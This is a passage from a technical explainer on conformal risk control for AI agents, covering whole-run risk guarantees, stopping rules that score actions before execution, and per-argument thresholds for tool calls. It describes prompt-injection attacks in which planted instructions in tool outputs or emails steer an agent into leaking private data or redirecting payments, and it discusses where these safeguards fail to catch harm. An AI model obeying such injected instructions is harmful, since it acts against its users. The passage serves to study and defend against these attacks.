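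A window also reacts slowly to sudden changes. Suppose the error rate jumps from 5% to 50% and labels arrive 50 steps late, as in the experiments. The average over the window's 1,024 inputs passes 20% only about 390 steps after the jump, no matter how many of them the controller labels. The alarms reported in the experiments came within about 20 steps, but mainly from unlabelled signals, such as changes in the model's confidence, which give no guarantee about risk. A betting alarm with a well-chosen bet and δ = 0.05 would typically go off about 13 answers after such a jump, plus the label delay, but it would need the outcome of every answer.

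## Can a guarantee cover a whole sequence of actions?

An AI agent that answers a research question may search for documents, call a calculator and then write a summary. Each step uses the results of earlier ones, so one bad document can cause errors in every later step. The user cares whether the whole run went well, and a low error rate at each step does not ensure that.

Suppose each of ten steps fails with probability 2%. At least one step fails in 18% of runs if the failures are independent, and in 20% if no run has more than one failure. Li (2026) points out in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* that the sum of the step limits, here 20%, is always a valid limit for the run. The 18% figure is valid only if each step's guarantee also holds among runs in which every earlier step succeeded. A designer who wants at most 2% of runs to fail could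 limit each step to 0.2%, but conformal risk control would then need at least 499 calibration cases for every step.

Calibrating on whole runs avoids this. Each run counts as one case with one loss, as each series did in the multi-step forecasts, and a 2% target needs only 49 runs. The proof assumes only that whole runs are exchangeable, so steps within a run may depend on one another in any way. That assumption fails if the agent carries notes from one run into the next. A hundred runs of ten steps each also provide only 100 cases, rather than 1,000.

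### From step scores to a rule for the run

*ToolChain-CRC*, from June 2026, applies conformal risk control in this way to agents that retrieve documents and call tools. Each step gets a risk score *s* between 0 and 1, such as one minus the retrieval system's confidence in a document. The score for the run is

1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*_T).

Ten steps with scores of 0.02 give a run score of 0.18, and any run with a step scored 0.5 gets at least 0.5. The formula combines the scores as if they were probabilities of independent failures. The guarantee holds even if they aren't, because the run score is only used to rank runs. But the formula does penalise long runs, so a hundred steps at 0.02 give 0.87.

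For the calibration runs, a person or an automatic checker also records which steps failed. The system accepts a run if its score is at most λ. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run with at least one failed step, and 0 otherwise. Here a larger λ makes the system less cautious, the reverse of the earlier convention, so conformal risk control picks the largest λ that passes its usual test. The proof is the same, with runs in place of inputs. The theorem adds an allowance for searching a finite list of thresholds, but the allowance is unnecessary if the system refuses every run when no threshold passes.

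The controlled quantity, "accepted-trajectory risk", is a marginal risk, although its name suggests a selective risk. It is marginal because refused runs count as zero and stay in the average.

### What a check of the final answer misses

Let *A* be 1 if the system accepts a run, *V* be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and *U* be 1 if an earlier step failed. The marginal risk for the whole run is

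E[*A* · *V*] + E[*A* · (1 − *V*) · *U*].

The second term counts answers that look right but rest on a failed step. Suppose the system accepts 60 runs out of 100. Three of those end in a wrong answer, and five others give a plausible answer based on a document that does not support it. Over all 100 runs, checking only final answers gives a risk of 3%, but the whole-run risk is 8%.

The guarantee requires only the loss to account for earlier steps, although the researchers conclude that the score must account for them. If the calibration labels cover the whole run, conformal risk control limits the risk for the whole run even when the score is based only on the final answer, but the system may then have to refuse more runs.

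The method was tested on simulated agents and on question answering with passages from SQuAD. In each test, retrieval or tool use became less reliable after calibration. The table gives the marginal risks after this shift, for a target risk of 8%.

| Test | Final-answer score | Whole-run score, no drift adjustment | ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Simulated retrieval and tools | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
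| SQuAD retrieval | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SQuAD retrieval, answer and check | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Running agent on SQuAD | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

Scoring the whole run brought most of the improvement in every test except the last. The exchangeability theorem does not cover these risks because they were measured after a shift. The comparison also cannot separate the failures that a final-answer check misses from the effect of the shift.

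In the last test, ToolChain-CRC accepted 13.6% of the shifted tasks. Accepted failures made up 5.5% of all shifted tasks, so its selective risk, the failure rate among accepted tasks, was about 40%. The final-answer rule accepted 43.6% and had a selective risk of 81%. Retrieval failed on 91% of the shifted tasks, so any system that accepted 13.6% of them had to accept many failures.

### Drift and alarms during a run

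To handle drift, the method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current one. It also lowers the target by a Hoeffding margin based on the effective sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the marginal risk is then at most

α + *L* · *D*,

where *D* is the distance between the distributions of current runs and weighted calibration runs, and *L* limits how much the risk can change per unit of distance.

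Both quantities are unknown, so the researchers estimate *L* from past differences in failure rates and *D* from the difference between average features. Two distributions can have the same average and still differ, so the estimate of *D* can be too low. In one test, the combined margin for drift and sampling error had a median of 67.5 percentage points, far too large to support an 8% target. The measured risk was 0.3%, but the system refused 98% of runs.

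The running-agent test doesn't fit the published formula well. Its effective sample size averaged 321, so with 100 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding margin alone would be 10.4 points, and the system would have refused everything. The experiment must have used either very few thresholds or a smaller margin.

An alarm can also stop a run before it finishes. Like the betting monitors in the previous section, it multiplies evidence after each step and has a false-alarm probability of at most δ. If the factor for each step comes from Hoeffding's inequality and the target is 8%, one failed step can multiply the evidence by at most 5.4. With δ = 0.1, the evidence must grow by a factor of 10 to trigger the alarm, so a single fatal step cannot trigger it on its own. Computing the evidence also requires each step's loss during the run, which usually means relying on an automatic checker.

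### Harm done before the agent stops

Refusing a run after it finishes is enough if the system can still withhold the answer, but not if the agent has already sent an email. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each action before the agent carries it out and stops the run at the first score above λ. The loss is 1 if a listed harm, such as a leak of private data, happened before the stop. Raising λ never stops a run earlier, so it never lowers this loss, and the usual rule therefore limits the expected share of runs with harm.

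Calibration replays recorded runs to find where each λ would have stopped them. This is valid only if the safeguard does not affect a run before stopping it. A warning or a request to try again could change the agent's later actions, and the recordings would not include those changes.

A limit on the rate of harmful actions can still allow harm in every run. If every run has 20 actions and one of them is harmful, the harm rate is 5% per action but 100% per run. Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain planted instructions, using 984 recorded runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter models. A rule that limited the per-action rate kept that rate within its limit, but at three of the four reported settings, harm occurred in as many runs as with no safeguard (13% of runs at two settings and about 23% at the third).

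Rules calibrated on the total harm in a run kept average harm within budget, but at strict budgets they stopped almost every run. Giving the scorer only the records linked to the proposed action roughly halved its input at intermediate budgets and let the agent complete more tasks. Yu and colleagues found that randomly selecting the same number of records worked about as well on AgentDojo, so the benefit there came mainly from the shorter input.

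### Separate limits for risky arguments

Averages can also hide harm inside a single tool call. In a payment call, text from an untrusted email may reasonably influence an accompanying message, but it should never set the destination account. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, sort a call's arguments by role, such as destination, credential, command or content, and run conformal risk control separately for each role. The loss is 1 if untrusted text changed an argument against the user's wishes and the system let it through. The risk score is the argument's similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request.

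Destinations made up about 12% of arguments in their data, so a 1% limit over all arguments could allow violations in about 8% of destinations. Calibrating each role separately prevents this but requires enough cases in each role. Each model had at least 145 calibration destinations, enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 credentials. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with other high-risk roles, so the guarantee covers the pool as a whole but not credentials separately.

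With a 1% limit and six language models, separate thresholds for each argument role let through violations in 0.0% to 0.3% of destinations. Single thresholds either exceeded the limit, by as much as 20 percentage points, or blocked almost all useful work for at least one model. When the thresholds stayed fixed and the model or the attack changed, separate thresholds met a 2% limit in all eight conditions, while a single threshold met it in 66% of cases on average. Separate thresholds without any conformal correction did equally well in this test, so dividing the arguments by role explains the gain.

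The agents completed fewer tasks with the safeguard. Without a defence, they completed 35%. With separate thresholds, they completed 10% when the system rejected suspicious calls and 25% when it restored suspicious arguments to trusted values. These estimates come from recorded runs, so they do not show how an agent would respond to a blocked call.

The controlled risk is again marginal, an average over every argument in a role, including blocked arguments and those that nobody attacked. If attackers target only 1% of destinations, a 1% limit holds even when every attack succeeds. This problem did not show in these tests because attackers targeted 85% to 94% of destinations. Rahman and colleagues also describe calibrating on attacked arguments alone, which limits the success rate of attacks however rare they are.

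Their main experiments treat each argument as a separate case, although one run may contain several related arguments. Using one argument per role from each run would avoid this dependence.

### One attempt under a fixed token budget

A language model's reasoning is also a sequence of dependent steps. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, study models that must answer mathematics problems within a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the system stops the reasoning and makes the model write an answer. Forcing an answer recovers many correct answers but also produces more wrong ones.

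Tail-CRC decides whether to submit an answer from a single attempt. It scores each token in the answer text, including the explanation, by its improbability under the model, then averages the scores of the least probable tenth. Scoring only the final number would miss uncertainty in the derivation. Each problem and its one attempt count as a single case, so dependence between tokens does not affect the guarantee.

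With 300 calibration problems and a 6.5% target, at most 18 wrong calibration answers may pass. The expected marginal risk is then at most 19/301, or 6.3%. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on two sets of math problems.

| Problems and token limit | Correct, before and after filtering | Wrong, before and after filtering | Selective risk after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4K | 41.4% → 33.9% | 18.9% → 7.1% | 17% |
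| DAPO, 8K | 57.5% → 39.1% | 26.4% → 5.9% | 13% |
| Omni-MATH, 4K | 29.3% → 16.7% | 30.3% → 5.8% | 26% |
| Omni-MATH, 8K | 38.8% → 18.0% | 41.8% → 6.5% | 27% |

About a quarter of the submitted Omni-MATH answers were still wrong, although the marginal risk met its target. Chen and Li clearly distinguish the marginal risk from the selective risk, which is the error rate among submitted answers, and also tried to certify the selective risk with *Learn then Test*. On Omni-MATH, only 3 of 72 attempts with their score succeeded, and all three had a target of 30%. The marginal risk measured on test problems met its target in 28 of 36 settings. Its guarantee holds on average, so some misses are allowed.

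Thresholds did not always transfer between the two problem sets. With the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the DAPO threshold accepted every valid Omni-MATH answer, including wrong answers to 9.8% to 12.8% of all problems.

Penalising wrong answers during training was a poor substitute for calibration. On DAPO with the 4K limit, a penalty cut wrong answers from 18.9% to 10.2% but also cut correct ones from 41.4% to 29.4%. The model ran out of tokens more often, which carried no penalty. A guess more likely to be wrong than right, by contrast, had a negative expected reward. After the same calibration, correct answers exceeded wrong ones by 26.8 percentage points without the penalty and 19.6 with it.

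### When a policy changes its own data

Past runs are a poor guide if the agent is about to behave differently. A similar problem arises when people respond to a decision rule, as when a bank's lending policy changes how its customers spend. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from a completely safe threshold and loosen it in stages, collecting new data each time. They add a safety margin proportional to the change in the threshold. This keeps the risk within its target at every stage with high probability, but only if the margin exceeds the true rate at which people's responses change the risk. The designer has to guess that rate.

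An agent that changes its own behaviour has better information, because it can calculate how likely it is to take each action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to move gradually from a safe policy to a new one trained for higher performance. The method caps each action's probability under the new policy at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

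Suppose a cautious action causes harm 2% of the time and a bold one 20%. The safe policy chooses the bold action 10% of the time, and the new policy chooses it 80%.

| β | Chance of the bold action | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 14% |
| 8 | 80% | 16.4% |

The search starts with a small β and stops at the first value whose estimated risk is too high. With plenty of data and a 10% target, it would choose β = 1 from this list. The estimate weights each recorded action by its probability under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the safe policy. It also includes the largest possible loss for the next action, as in the rule for covariate shift.

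After several rounds, the data come from several policies, each chosen using earlier results. Computing the exact weights then requires considering every order in which the recorded cases could have arisen. A case's weight is the share of the total probability that comes from orders in which it is last. Twenty cases can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so the researchers approximate the past policies by a single mixture.

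With exact weights, and losses between 0 and *B*, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, *B* − α) · ε.

Here ε limits the relative change in the chosen β when a different case is left out of the data. If ε is 5%, α is 10% and *B* is 1, the excess is at most 4.5 percentage points. The guarantee holds on average over calibration draws and situations. It assumes that the distribution of situations stays the same, so it does not cover users who change their requests in response to the agent.

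Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing training data from three datasets, where some choices broke an artificial constraint. The share of violations stayed at the 20% target while prediction error fell, in some cases further than without the limit. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial version of a biological design problem. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Limits above 60% slightly improved the best results by wasting fewer trials, but results at such loose limits are little evidence of how well the method would work in safety-critical use.

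### A high-probability version for online learning

Even with an average guarantee, a particular policy's risk can be well above the target. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (November 2026), Guo, Prinster and colleagues address this problem and replace the mixture approximation. They build a table with a row for each policy and a column for each case, including a hypothetical next one. Each entry is the probability that the policy assigns to the action in that case. They rescale the table until every row and column sums to 1, then use the last row as the weights.

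This approximation can be inaccurate for very small samples. For example, a sample might contain one cautious and one bold action, one chosen by the safe policy above and the other by the newer policy with β = 2. The exact probability that the newer policy chose the bold action is 90%, but the rescaled table gives 75%. The error shrinks when many cases come from the safe policy, and Guo and colleagues found it small in their tests.

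To get a high-probability guarantee, the method estimates how far any candidate policy's true risk might exceed its estimated risk. It multiplies each case's contribution to the error by a random number drawn from a normal distribution, adds up the results for each policy, and records the largest total. Repeating this many times gives a margin that covers the largest error with probability about 1 − δ. The agent may use any policy whose estimated risk plus the margin is at most α. If no policy qualifies, it uses a known safe policy.

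The guarantee is asymptotic. As rounds accumulate, the probability that the chosen policy exceeds its target in a given round falls to δ or below. The guarantee does not cover all rounds together, so with δ = 0.1, ten rounds in a hundred could exceed the target.

The researchers tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions. On all three tasks, it had the lowest risk of the methods compared and met its targets about as often as intended. The cancer test began with only 50 cases for training and calibration combined, so a large-sample theorem offers little assurance about the early rounds.

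In the first two tasks, the method limited missed cancers and the chance of picking the worst investment. On SafetyBench, it limited the selective risk, with a target of 10% and δ = 0.2. The SafetyBench task used a series of models fixed in advance, so it tested changing policies without the feedback from data to policy that the method was designed to handle.
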